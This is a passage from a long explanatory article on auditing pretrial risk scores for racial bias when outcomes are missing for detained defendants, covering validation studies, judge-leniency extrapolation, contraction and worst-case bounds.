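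The main illustration is a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, where approval and repayment both depend on the number of bank accounts and late payments. Using only approved applicants, the researchers adjusted the cutoffs to equalize the groups' chances of approval among people who would repay. At every setting they tried, this gave the disadvantaged group a higher cutoff than they would have chosen with everyone's outcomes. Weighting corrected this when they had data on the whole population's features.

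Courts have those data because they hold a file for every defendant. But the simulation also assumes that approvals depended only on recorded features, so the repair, like any other weighting, can fail when judges rely on information that was not recorded.

### How validation studies test for racial bias

California requires each pretrial agency that uses a risk tool to validate it at least once every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page.

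Besides the regression, most of these studies report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who appeared, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A widely used convention labels values from 0.55 to 0.63 "fair" and from 0.64 to 0.70 "good."

AUC, like the error rates, is conditioned on what people did, so detention distorts it in the same way. In the 1,000-defendant example, the true AUC is 0.67 in both groups. Among released defendants, with judges choosing at random, it is 0.64 in A and 0.60 in B. Validators would rate the score good for A and fair for B, though the whole difference would come from the judges' detention decisions.

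Equal AUCs don't rule out a disparity either, because AUC measures only how well a score ranks people within a group. Suppose group A keeps its misconduct rates of 50 percent for flagged people and 20 percent for the rest, while the rates in B are 33 and 11 percent. Flagged people in B now have a misconduct rate 17 points lower than flagged people in A, but AUC is 0.67 in both groups. The interaction term d in a logistic regression is also zero, because the odds of misconduct in B are half those in A at both score levels. The difference appears only in c, the coefficient on group, so a study that reports just AUC and the interaction will miss it.

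### Bernalillo County, New Mexico

Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, analyzed 22,387 felony cases from the county that includes Albuquerque. They dropped another 9,901 closed cases, 31 percent of the combined total, in which the defendant had no time in the community.

The PSA's scales for missed hearings and new arrests had similar AUCs for Hispanic, white, Native American and Black defendants, ranging from 0.62 to 0.67. The researchers concluded that the PSA was reasonably well calibrated by race, but the AUCs don't show that, and some of the study's other results suggest otherwise. Compared with Hispanic defendants who had the same score on the relevant scale, Native American defendants had 21 percent lower odds of a new arrest and 36 percent higher odds of missing a hearing. So the PSA may overstate Native American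 defendants' risk of a new arrest and understate their risk of missing a hearing.

These odds come from a regression that also controls for time spent in the community, a questionable control because skipping court can prolong a case. A plain comparison of missed hearings at each score showed no significant racial differences. The researchers also tried a regression with score-by-race interactions, but the version for missed hearings produced no estimate.

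The clearest problem was with the flag for violent crime. Its AUC for Black defendants was 0.53, with an interval that included 0.5, so it may be no better than chance for them. Severson and Ferguson's limitations section discusses causal claims and how far the results apply to other counties, but not the defendants who stayed in jail.

### Pennington County, South Dakota

Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, began with 20,326 cases and kept 4,570. The largest exclusion was 8,320 cases that were still open. They also removed 118 cases in which the judge refused bail and 2,956 in which the judge set bail, because the county's data did not show who had paid. The share of these defendants who stayed in jail is therefore unknown. The study covers only people whom the court released on their own promise to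 return.

Native American people make up about 10 percent of the county's population and 50 percent of its jail population. Among released defendants, the share who missed a hearing varied with the PSA score like this.

| PSA score for missed hearings | Native American | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 44% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% |
| 6 (highest risk) | 40% | 47% |

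The score works as intended for white defendants, but among Native American defendants the lowest score is associated with the most missed hearings. The interaction term was statistically significant, and Zottola and colleagues recommended that the county stop using this score to set release conditions.

Selection probably doesn't explain a 41-point gap at a score of 1 if the court released most people with that score on a promise alone. The way staff recorded outcomes may explain some of it. They logged only the first failure in each case, so a person arrested again before missing a hearing counts as never having missed one. Defendants with high scores are more likely to be arrested, so the records could make them appear to miss fewer hearings than they do.

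The totals also seem inconsistent. If no case can have both outcomes, then 74 percent of cases had one or the other and 26 percent had neither, but the study's summary reports that about two-thirds had neither.

The score for new arrests had a "good" AUC for white defendants and a "fair" AUC for Native American defendants. Different detention rates at the same score can produce such a difference, as they did for the invented groups. Zottola and colleagues excluded people held without bail because they had no opportunity to fail, and recommended repeating the study with a broader sample. They also noticed that released defendants had surprisingly high scores, and that the most common score for missed hearings was 5.

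Their summary of eight earlier PSA validations that ran the interaction test by race suggests that Pennington is an extreme case of a common result. Five found that the relationship between the missed-hearing score and missed hearings differed by race, three found such a difference for new arrests, and none found one for violent arrests.

The pattern also appears outside the PSA. *Differential prediction and disparate impact of pretrial risk assessments in practice* (2022), a peer-reviewed study of 2,570 defendants assessed with Indiana's pretrial tool, found that the tool predicted outcomes less well for Black defendants than for white ones.

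### A statewide study without data on race

A newer validation of the PSA, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), could not test for racial bias because race or ethnicity was missing for 64.6 percent of the cases it analyzed. The study was meant to cover all of New Mexico, but it kept only 10,872 of the 53,268 cases received, from two of the six judicial districts, mostly because jail records elsewhere were unreliable.

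The researchers say they excluded anyone who stayed in custody throughout the case, but they list only 83.4 percent of the sample as released before trial. If the remaining 1,800 or so people were in jail, the study counted them as having come to court and stayed out of trouble. The discrepancy may instead be a recording error, and the published figures do not show which explanation is correct.

### San Francisco's check on who stays in jail

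An older study, Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, deals most directly with selection. They started with 13,411 people who had a PSA score between 2016 and 2019 and left out the 3,530 (26 percent) who were in jail for the whole pretrial period. They tested for bias with the regression and compared error rates. Among released defendants, the score for new arrests was calibrated by race, but the score for missed hearings and the flag for violent crime were not.

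They acknowledge that using only released people gives "a biased sample." Detained defendants averaged 4.1 on the score for new arrests, compared with 3.2 for released defendants, and 31 percent of them had the violence flag, compared with 12 percent of those released. Error rates calculated from released defendants are probably too low, because so many of the flagged people are missing.

Skog and Lacoe then found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to stay in jail, but that the difference disappeared among people with the same PSA score. They take this as a sign that judges did not select defendants for release differently by race, at least on the factors in the data.

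That is useful evidence against one of the problems in the 1,000-defendant example, where judges released half of A's flagged members and a quarter of B's, but it doesn't address the other. Judges could release 200 flagged people from each group, choosing at random in A and choosing the safest in B. Race would then have no relation to detention among people with the same score. But if 30 percent of B's released flagged members committed misconduct and 50 percent of A's did, the score would still look biased against B. Ruling that out requires some information about the people who stayed in jail, and Skog and Lacoe note that validation studies usually don't examine whether the risk levels fit detained people.

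## How can differences between judges fill in the missing outcomes?

Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so their cases supply some of the missing outcomes. If a strict judge detains 40 of every 100 defendants, nobody learns what those 40 would have done. But if a lenient judge hears 100 similar defendants and detains only 10, the lenient judge's cases include outcomes for about 30 people like those the strict judge detained. An auditor still can't tell what any particular detained person would have done, but a disparity audit needs only group averages.

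The comparison fails if the two judges hear different kinds of defendants. In New York City between 2008 and 2013, according to Arnold and colleagues, a supervising judge in each of the five county courthouses put bail judges on a rotating schedule of day and night shifts, and a coordinator spread cases evenly among the open courtrooms. Hearings took place soon after arrest, so police and lawyers could hardly predict which judge would hear a case. The researchers therefore treat the choice of judge as random among cases with the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month.

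In the case files, a defendant's race, age, record and charges together did not predict the judge's leniency at the usual standard of significance. The clearest exception is that Black defendants with a recent rearrest faced judges whose release rates were 0.04 percentage points lower than those of the judges other Black defendants faced, a difference too small to matter. Having a judge who was one percentage point more lenient made a defendant 0.96 percentage points more likely to be released before trial.

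### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called *contraction*, which uses these differences to compare a risk score with human judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants.

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The files hold an outcome for each of them.
2. Rank them by risk score, using a score that the analyst fitted to other cases.
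3. Remove the 20 people with the highest scores, as if the score had sent them to jail.
4. Count the misconduct among the remaining 70 and compare it with the misconduct among the 70 people whom the stricter judge released.

If 18 of the 90 people the lenient judge released commit misconduct, and 9 of those 18 are among the 20 people with the highest scores, detaining those 20 would leave 70 people released and 9 cases of misconduct. If 12 of the 70 people the stricter judge released commit misconduct, the score has done better than that judge at the same release rate.

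Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to New York City, using missed hearings as the outcome. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency and started from the people whom the most lenient fifth released. Judges in the next fifth detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9 percent fewer missed hearings. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1 percent reduction by detaining the full 6.6. Across all four comparisons, the algorithm could match the stricter judges with about 48 percent as many additional detentions. The stricter judges detained additional people from all levels of predicted risk, not just the riskiest.

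Contraction can only detain more people than the lenient judge did. In the example, nobody knows what the 10 people the lenient judge detained would have done if released, so the method can't evaluate a score that would have released some of them, or any policy that releases more than 90 people. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimate, that an algorithm could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, comes from a different simulation. That simulation releases people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to fill in outcomes for them.

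This limit matters even more in an audit of error rates. Among the 90 people the lenient judge released, the score flags 9 of the 18 who commit misconduct, so its true positive rate appears to be 50 percent. If 6 of the 10 detained people would also have committed misconduct, and the score flags 5 of them, the actual rate is 14 out of 24, or 58 percent.

### A judge who releases everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extrapolate beyond the most lenient judge's release rate to estimate two averages for each group: μ(g), the share with misconduct potential, and ρ(g), the share who are both flagged and have misconduct potential. Together with the share flagged, which is in the files, these determine both of the group's error rates.

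A comparison of two groups therefore has four unknowns. The two values of ρ(g) can also be written as covariances, since

Cov(flag, Y*) = ρ(g) − μ(g) × [share flagged(g)]

An auditor therefore needs to know how risky each group is on average and how closely the score's flags follow misconduct potential within it.

If one judge released everyone, the auditor could get all four numbers by counting, because every defendant would have an outcome and random assignment would make that judge's defendants representative of the whole court's. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues measure how the two averages change from stricter to more lenient judges, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

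Here is an invented group with four judges.

| Judge's release rate | Misconduct among the released | Flagged and committed misconduct, among the released | Apparent true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| 70% | 22% | 10% | 45% |
| 80% | 24% | 12% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 28% | 16% | 57% |

Each ten-point increase in the release rate adds two points to both averages, so at full release μ is 28 percent and ρ is 16 percent. The true positive rate is 16/28, or 57 percent. An auditor who had data only on the defendants released by the strictest judge would report a true positive rate of 40 percent. If the score flags 30 percent of the group, 14 percent of the group are flagged but would behave. Since 72 percent of the group would behave, the false positive rate is 14/72, or 19 percent. The auditor then repeats the calculation for the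 other group and compares the rates.

The straight line implies a misconduct rate for the people whom even the most lenient judge detains. Out of 100 defendants, the judge who releases 90 percent has 23.4 cases of misconduct, and the imaginary judge who releases everyone has 28. The last ten people therefore account for 4.6 cases, a rate of 46 percent. The rate was 42 percent for the ten before them and 38 percent for the ten before those. The extrapolation assumes that this steady rise continues.

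It doesn't assume that lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would, as the earlier method for finding marginal defendants did. To see why, suppose a judge ranks defendants from safest (0) to riskiest (1), and the misconduct rate at rank v is μ + λ(v − ½). The number λ measures the judge's skill, and a judge with λ = 0 is ranking people at random. If the judge releases the share κ who rank as safest, the average misconduct rate among them is

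μ + ½ × λ × (κ − 1)

When κ is 1, the second term is zero regardless of the judge's skill. Judges with different levels of skill therefore follow different lines, but all the lines meet at μ. If skill is unrelated to leniency, a single straight line fitted to all the judges also reaches μ when κ is 1. If skill tends to rise or fall with leniency, the points follow a curve, and the analyst has to fit a curve instead.

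### Auditing an algorithm in New York

Arnold and colleagues tried the method on an algorithm they built. The algorithm combines many small decision trees to predict misconduct from 38 facts about the defendant's age, record and charges, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They fitted it to released defendants, applied it to all 595,186 cases, and had it recommend release for the 73 percent with the lowest predicted risk, the same share the city's 268 judges released.

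The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, the gap was about 8 points, so differences in risk explain only a small part of the overall gap. The researchers put the unwarranted share of the overall gap at 77 percent in their abstract and 76 percent in the main text.

The published averages also allow an approximate calculation of the error rates. Here "flagged" means that the algorithm did not recommend release.

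| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Recommended for release | 78% | 68% |
| Recommended for release and would commit misconduct | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Flagged, among people who would commit misconduct | 35% | 51% |
| Flagged, among people who would not | 15% | 17% |
| Misconduct rate among flagged people | 56% | 70% |

The disparity comes mainly from white defendants who would commit misconduct but whom the algorithm would release. Among people who would commit misconduct, the algorithm flags about half of the Black defendants but only a third of the white ones. Among those who would not, the gap is small, and Arnold and colleagues report that it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An auditor who checked only for wrongly flagged people would probably have missed the disparity.

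A calibration audit would reach the opposite conclusion. Flagged Black defendants have a higher misconduct rate than flagged white defendants, so by that measure the algorithm is too lenient toward Black defendants, although the estimates for flagged people are noisy. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore also appears in estimates from a real court.

The researchers repeated the audit with a simpler regression score modeled on the PSA. Their data had no record of pending charges, and they used prior arrest in place of past incarceration. The unwarranted gap was 6.7 points, or 74 percent of the raw gap of 9.1 points. This suggests the disparity does not depend on complicated machine learning, but the researchers did not audit the PSA itself, which assigns fixed points and uses a separate scale for each outcome.

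They also calculated the disparity in the ordinary way, from released defendants only. For the main algorithm, the result was 1.2 points lower than the corrected estimate, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. A released-only audit in New York would have found a disparity in the right direction but about 15 percent too small. That error is modest, but the invented courts with two identical groups show that it can be much larger elsewhere, and an auditor can't tell how large it is without some way of correcting for selection.

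### How far to trust the last stretch

Arnold and colleagues fitted three kinds of curve to the judges' data: a straight line, a quadratic, and a *local linear* fit, which gives most weight to judges with release rates close to the point of interest. The first column of numbers below is their estimate of Δ, the average of the two error-rate gaps. The other columns are approximations derived from their averages. All numbers are in percentage points, and a positive one means the algorithm flags Black defendants more often.

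| Curve | Overall disparity Δ | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.6 | 11 | 7 |
| Quadratic | 8.0 | 27 | −2 |
| Local linear | 7.9 | 16 | 3 |

The overall disparity hardly changes with the curve, but its two parts change a great deal. If the estimate of ρ for a group is too high, the group's estimated true positive rate will be too high and its estimated false positive rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancel in the average. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence that this algorithm treats equally risky people differently. The auditor can be much less certain whether it flags more Black defendants who would have behaved well, because that depends on which curve the auditor chooses.

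Arnold and colleagues checked the extrapolation with a placebo test. They predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded characteristics, which gave them a substitute outcome whose true average they knew, because they could calculate it for detained people too. They then extended the curves to full release using only the predictions for released defendants, and compared the results with the true averages for everyone. All three curves gave estimates close to the true averages. The 95 percent interval for the local linear fit included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly excluded the one for white defendants.

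The test shows that the curves can correct for selection based on recorded facts, but not that they can correct for selection based on things only the judge saw, such as how a defendant came across at the hearing. If the people nearly every judge detains are held because of something alarming that isn't in any file, actual misconduct could rise steeply as the release rate nears 100% while predicted misconduct does not.

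Some of the points near full release also depend partly on a statistical adjustment. A judge whose adjusted release rate is above 90 percent may have released a smaller share of defendants, in courtrooms where defendants were riskier than average. The adjustment assumes that courtroom and shift affect every judge's release rate in the same way. When Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption in their study of judges' own decisions, the estimates stayed similar, but the standard errors became too large to rule out a disparity of zero. An auditor who distrusts the extrapolation can use the lenient judges' files to calculate bounds instead.

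### The same test for judges

The researchers developed the extrapolation to audit judges before they applied it to algorithms. To audit a judge, an auditor has to estimate only two unknowns, the average misconduct potential of each group. The auditor doesn't need to extrapolate ρ, because the records include everyone the judge released who then committed misconduct. Auditing an algorithm's recommendations also requires extrapolating ρ, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained.

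An example from Arnold and colleagues shows how the two averages are enough. Groups L and H each have 100 defendants, and 25 in L and 75 in H would commit misconduct if released. In both groups, a judge releases 80 percent of the defendants who would not commit misconduct and 20 percent of those who would. The judge therefore releases 65 people from L (60 + 5) and 35 from H (20 + 15), a gap of 30 percentage points, even though the judge treats equally risky people identically.

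To remove the effect of risk, the analyst reweights the released defendants so that both groups have the same mix. With μ for the share of all defendants who have misconduct potential, here one half, the weights are

(1 − μ) / (1 − μ(g)) for a released person who behaved

μ / μ(g) for a released person who committed misconduct

In group L these are 2/3 and 2, which gives 60 × 2/3 + 5 × 2 = 50. In group H they are 2 and 2/3, which gives 20 × 2 + 15 × 2/3 = 50, so the gap disappears, as it should.

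This reweighting gave the lowest corrected gap for New York, 4.2 points, so about two thirds of the original 6.8-point gap is unwarranted even on the most cautious estimate. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of the judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The disparities were larger among stricter judges and in Manhattan and Queens, and judges with a large disparity in the first half of their cases tended to have one in the second half too.

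The disparity would vanish only if the extrapolation were badly wrong for one group. If white defendants' average misconduct potential is 34.6 percent, as estimated, Black defendants' average would have to be 51.6 percent instead of the estimated 43.6 percent.

By the same measure, the algorithm's disparity is about 8 points, nearly twice that of the judges at the same overall release rate. The algorithm is also little more accurate than the judges. About 22 percent of all defendants were released and committed misconduct under the judges, and 19 to 22 percent would have done so under the algorithm's recommendations, depending on the curve. This advantage is smaller than the contraction results suggest, although those counted only missed hearings.

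### Removing the disparity from the inputs

After an audit finds a disparity, the court still has to work out how to fix the score. Kallus and Zhou showed that equalizing error rates among released defendants can make the disparity worse. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the differences between judges to correct the score's inputs.

They work with scores that add up weighted facts, as the PSA does. For such a score, the average gap between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential is

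Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + ... + Γₖβₖ

Here βₖ is the weight on fact k, and Γₖ is the gap in that fact between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than equally risky white defendants, and a conviction adds 15 points to the predicted risk. This fact alone then raises Black defendants' scores by 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 points on average.

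To correct fact k, the designer subtracts Γₖ from it for every Black defendant. If Γₖ is 0.1, a conviction counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and no conviction counts as −0.1 instead of 0. The adjusted fact no longer differs on average between equally risky groups, and neither does any score that adds up adjusted facts. The designer then fits new weights to the adjusted facts.

To calculate Γₖ, the designer has to know how each fact is related to misconduct potential in the whole population, including detained people. With twelve facts, this requires fourteen averages that involve Y*, and the researchers extrapolate each one across judges as before.

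In the April 2024 draft, Arnold and colleagues apply this method to twelve facts about defendants' records and charges in New York. A conventional score, fitted to released defendants, was 2.5 percentage points (8 percent) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. All twelve facts differed between equally risky Black and white defendants, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores.

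The adjusted score has no such gap, and its mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions are from the truth, is 12.1 percent lower than the conventional score's. These two benefits come from separate steps. Correcting for selection, with no adjustment for race, lowers the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changes the disparity. Adjusting the facts for race then removes the disparity and raises the error slightly. The error estimate also relies on the extrapolated averages, so if the extrapolation is off, the measured gain in accuracy will be off too.

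The draft includes two other repairs. One constrains the weights so that the terms of the sum cancel, and the other subtracts the average gap from each Black defendant's finished score. Both are about as accurate as adjusting the facts. The designer needs data on race to choose the constrained weights, but the weights are the same for everyone, so the court can calculate a score without knowing the defendant's race, and people with identical records get identical scores. Adjusting the facts or the finished score requires the defendant's race, and two people with identical records will get different scores if one is Black and the other white. No estimate can settle the disagreement between supporters of these adjustments, who can argue that identical records don't mean identical risk when policing has been unequal, and opponents, who can argue that the Constitution restricts courts from treating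 people differently by race.

Repairs built from released defendants alone also left only a small disparity, not distinguishable from zero. If that held elsewhere, a court with too few judges for the extrapolation could still use the method. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether it does, and New York is an easy test because the audit using only released defendants was also nearly right there.

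### What another court would need

Like the Chilean selection correction, the extrapolation assumes that judges influence misconduct only by deciding who goes free. Suppose that in the four-judge example, lenient judges also supervise people more closely, which lowers misconduct by 2 points at a release rate of 90 percent, by proportionally less at lower release rates, and not at all at 60 percent. The misconduct rates, from the strictest judge to the most lenient, become 20, 21.3, 22.7 and 24 percent, and the estimate for full release falls from 28 to 25.3 percent. If supervision works equally well in both groups, some of this error cancels when the groups are compared, but if it works better for one group, the auditor will find a difference in risk that doesn't exist.

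This problem is unusually small in the New York data, because 85 percent of the people released between 2008 and 2013 had no conditions and nearly all the others posted bail. It would be larger in newer data, because supervised release became the practical substitute for money bail after New York State's bail reform. *Quantifying Deterrence Effects in Judge Designs* (Pitman 2024) develops methods to estimate how much supervised release raises court appearance. If it does raise court appearance, judges who use it differently will have different misconduct rates for reasons unrelated to whom they detain.

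The method also needs many cases for each judge in each group, which is why Domínguez and colleagues could not use it for immigrants in Chile. The average New York judge released about 800 Black defendants, so chance typically moves the judge's misconduct rate by less than 2 percentage points. Chilean judges released about 4,900 immigrants in ten years. Even if only 250 judges had heard those cases, each would have released about 20 immigrants on average, and chance would typically move each judge's rate by about 10 points. Variation that large would hide the slope across judges.

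This limit applies even in New York when Arnold and colleagues divide the cases by type of charge. Among defendants charged with violent offenses, about 14 percent of the sample, they estimate that judges' unwarranted disparity is 10.7 points, with a standard error of 39.7. That estimate is too imprecise to be useful, although these are the cases where a court would most want to know the disparity.

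A county with three bail judges has too few to draw a curve, however many defendants they see. A large court that already uses a score can also calculate the score for defendants from before the court adopted it, if the old files contain the necessary facts. Those older cases may be better to use, because judges may differ less in whom they release once they follow the same score.

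## What can an audit conclude without guessing the missing outcomes?

A county with three bail judges cannot extrapolate to the misconduct rate under full release, but it can still calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. Suppose a court releases 75 percent of its defendants, and 24 percent of those released commit misconduct. Released defendants who commit misconduct are then 18 percent of all defendants (0.75 × 0.24). If everyone were released, the misconduct rate would be between 18 percent, if none of the 25 percent in jail would have committed misconduct, and 43 percent, if all of them would have. These limits are *worst-case bounds*, an approach that goes back to the economist Charles Manski's work on missing outcomes, beginning in 1989.

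With m for the misconduct rate among released people, the general form is

P(D = 1) × m ≤ μ ≤ P(D = 1) × m + P(D = 0)

The width of the range always equals the share of defendants in jail. More cases make the estimate of each end more precise but do not narrow the range. Only a higher release rate or an assumption about the people in jail can narrow it.

### Error rates in the worst case

In an error rate, the unknown outcomes appear in both the top and the bottom of a fraction. To bound the true positive rate, the auditor counts four sets of people in each group:

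- F₁: flagged people who went free and committed misconduct
- F₀: flagged people in jail
- U₁: low scorers who went free and committed misconduct
- U₀: low scorers in jail

The true positive rate then satisfies

F₁ / (F₁ + U₁ + U₀) ≤ TPR ≤ (F₁ + F₀) / (F₁ + F₀ + U₁)

The true value is at the lower end if, had they been released, every detained flagged person would have avoided misconduct and every detained low scorer would have committed it. It is at the upper end if the reverse is true.

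In one version of the earlier example, the score works identically for two groups of 1,000, but judges release a random half of A's flagged members and only the safest quarter of B's. They release all low scorers, so U₀ is zero.

| | Group A | Group B | Truth in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate, everyone | 22% to 42% | 15% to 45% | 32% |
| Misconduct rate, flagged people | 25% to 75% | 7.5% to 82.5% | 50% |
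| True positive rate | 45.5% to 71.4% | 20% to 73.3% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 17.2% to 38.5% | 12.7% to 43.5% | 29.4% |

Every range includes the true value, but A's range lies entirely inside B's in every row. B's true positive rate could be 51 points below A's or 28 points above it, so the auditor cannot say which group is worse off.

The auditor can say more about Δ, the average of the two error-rate gaps, because the extremes in the table cannot all occur together. If every detained person would have committed misconduct, a group's true positive rate is at its highest and its false positive rate is at its lowest, so the two partly offset each other in the average. Across every combination of outcomes for the 500 detained people, Δ ranges from about −8 to +6 points, where a positive number means the score flags B more often. The direction is still unknown, but the auditor can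 rule out a disparity of 10 points either way, even though most of B's flagged members are in jail.

### Limits on how different detained people are

The worst case includes implausible possibilities, such as all 300 of B's detained members being harmless. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how an auditor can exclude such cases by limiting how far detained people can differ from released people with the same recorded facts. The auditor can then vary that limit to see how much the answer depends on it, which is a form of *sensitivity analysis*.

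Applied to people who share a score s, their starting point is

P(Y* = 1 | S = s) = m(s) + q(s) × δ(s)

where m(s) is the misconduct rate among released people with that score, q(s) is the share in jail, and δ(s) is the detained people's rate minus the released people's. The auditor knows m and q and has to choose limits for δ. Setting δ to zero gives the same answer as weighting by score. Allowing every possible value gives the worst-case bounds.

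One way to set the limits is with multipliers:

Γ₁ × m(s) ≤ misconduct rate among the detained ≤ Γ₂ × m(s)

If the auditor assumes that detained people are at least as risky as released people with the same score, so that Γ₁ = 1, the true positive rates depend on Γ₂ as follows.

| Detained people are at most | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| as risky as released people | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as risky | 62.5% to 67.6% | 50% to 57.9% |
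| twice as risky | 62.5% to 71.4% | 50% to 63.6% |
| any risk, lower or higher | 45.5% to 71.4% | 20% to 73.3% |

With a limit of 1.5, the two ranges do not overlap, so the auditor will conclude that the score catches a larger share of A's misconduct than of B's. That conclusion is wrong because B's detained members are about 1.9 times as risky as its released flagged members (57 percent against 30 percent), which exceeds the limit.

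The auditor can find the smallest limit at which the disparity could disappear, rather than choosing a limit in advance. Here it is 1.9, where the two groups' ranges first touch. Rambachan and colleagues call this the "breakdown" level. A court can then discuss whether its judges could plausibly be that good at picking out risky people, and it should consider each group separately. If the auditor uses a single multiplier for both groups, B's rate stays below A's at every value, because in this example judges chose at random in one group and skillfully in the other.

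Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, not on bail decisions. An analysis that ignored hidden differences suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income than for lower-income applicants. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they report that changing the limits substantially alters both the predicted risks and the comparison between income groups.

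Their framework can also take its limits from a second outcome that exists for everyone. A bank may know whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on a credit card. Let a be how often the two outcomes agree among accepted people, and p the share of rejected people with the second outcome. If the outcomes agree equally often among rejected people, then

1 − a − p ≤ default rate among the rejected ≤ 1 − a + p

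as long as p is no larger than either a or 1 − a. With 85 percent agreement and 10 percent of rejected applicants defaulting on a card, the mortgage default rate among them is between 5 and 25 percent. A court could try arrests in the year after a case ends, since it can look these up for people it detained. But time in jail can affect a person's job and later arrests, so this record may say less about misconduct potential for detained people than for released ones.

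### Using judges without extending a trend

Judge assignment can narrow the bounds without any curve. Economists call it an *instrument* because it changes who goes free but, if chance assigns the cases, has no connection to misconduct potential. Every judge's defendants then have the same μ on average, so each judge's files give a separate worst-case range for the same number:

P(D = 1, Y = 1 | judge z) ≤ μ ≤ P(D = 1, Y = 1 | judge z) + P(D = 0 | judge z)

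The true μ must lie inside all of these ranges. For the four invented judges, who release 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, the ranges are 12 to 52 percent, 15.4 to 45.4, 19.2 to 39.2, and 23.4 to 33.4. The most lenient judge's range lies inside all the others, so μ is between 23.4 and 33.4 percent. The straight line through the same four judges gave an estimate of 28 percent.

If a fifth judge releases 85 percent of defendants and 30 percent of those released commit misconduct, this judge's range is 25.5 to 40.5 percent, which raises the lower end of the overall range to 25.5 percent. Only 23.4 of every 100 defendants assigned to the most lenient judge are released and commit misconduct, so the fifth judge must be releasing some people who commit misconduct and whom the most lenient judge would detain. Disagreement between judges can therefore narrow the overall range. Kolesár, Montiel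 Olea and Roth (2026) prove in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* that the common assumption that lenient judges release everyone strict judges would does not narrow it further.

Auditing a score also requires a range for ρ(g), the share of a group that the score flags and that would commit misconduct. If the most lenient of the original four judges detains only flagged people, the true positive rate is between 54 and 68 percent. The straight line gives 57 percent.

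With many judges, chance can make the range look too narrow. The method takes the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, which tend to come from judges whose numbers are extreme partly by luck. Kolesár and colleagues deal with this by first building a confidence band that covers all the judges' rates at once.

### New York without the curves

Kolesár and colleagues recalculated the disparity in New York judges' release decisions using judge-level summary figures provided by Peter Hull. The table shows their results for a policy of releasing everyone.

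| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate among released people | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Misconduct rate if judges released everyone, bounds | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
| 95 percent interval for the bounds | 29.2% to 49.1% | 23.4% to 41.9% |
| Same rate, from the three curves | 40.0% to 43.6% | 33.5% to 36.2% |
| Misconduct rate among detained people, bounds | 30.8% to 67.9% | 31.9% to 79.2% |

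The bounds are much wider than the differences between the curves. The ranges for Black and white defendants overlap from 32.3 to 39.2 percent, so they don't establish that Black defendants are riskier on average.

The disparity is more certain. White defendants are 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 9.6. The three curves give estimates of 4.3 to 5.4 points. The disparity remains because differences in risk explain little of the gap in release rates. Even in the most extreme case, where Black defendants are 15.4 points riskier than white defendants, the difference in risk accounts for only 2.8 points of the 6.8-point gap.

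This result required comparing judges. As a check, Arnold and colleagues also calculated bounds from the average over all released defendants. Kolesár and colleagues calculate that those bounds run from about −1 to 10 points, a range that includes zero disparity.

The reanalysis removes the curves but keeps the other assumptions, including that judges affect misconduct only through release. It starts from release rates that Arnold and colleagues had already adjusted for court and time. If that adjustment makes some judges look more lenient than they are, the resulting ranges will be too narrow. The confidence intervals also ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment, although the researchers' replication of the original estimates suggests that this matters little. The researchers did not audit a score. Doing so would require the same calculation for ρ(g).

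Policies that release some people but not everyone are harder to evaluate. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota requiring the stricter 90 percent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 percent, which is 80.2 percent for Black defendants and 83.2 percent for white defendants. Random assignment alone cannot narrow the misconduct rate among the newly released, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge currently releases.

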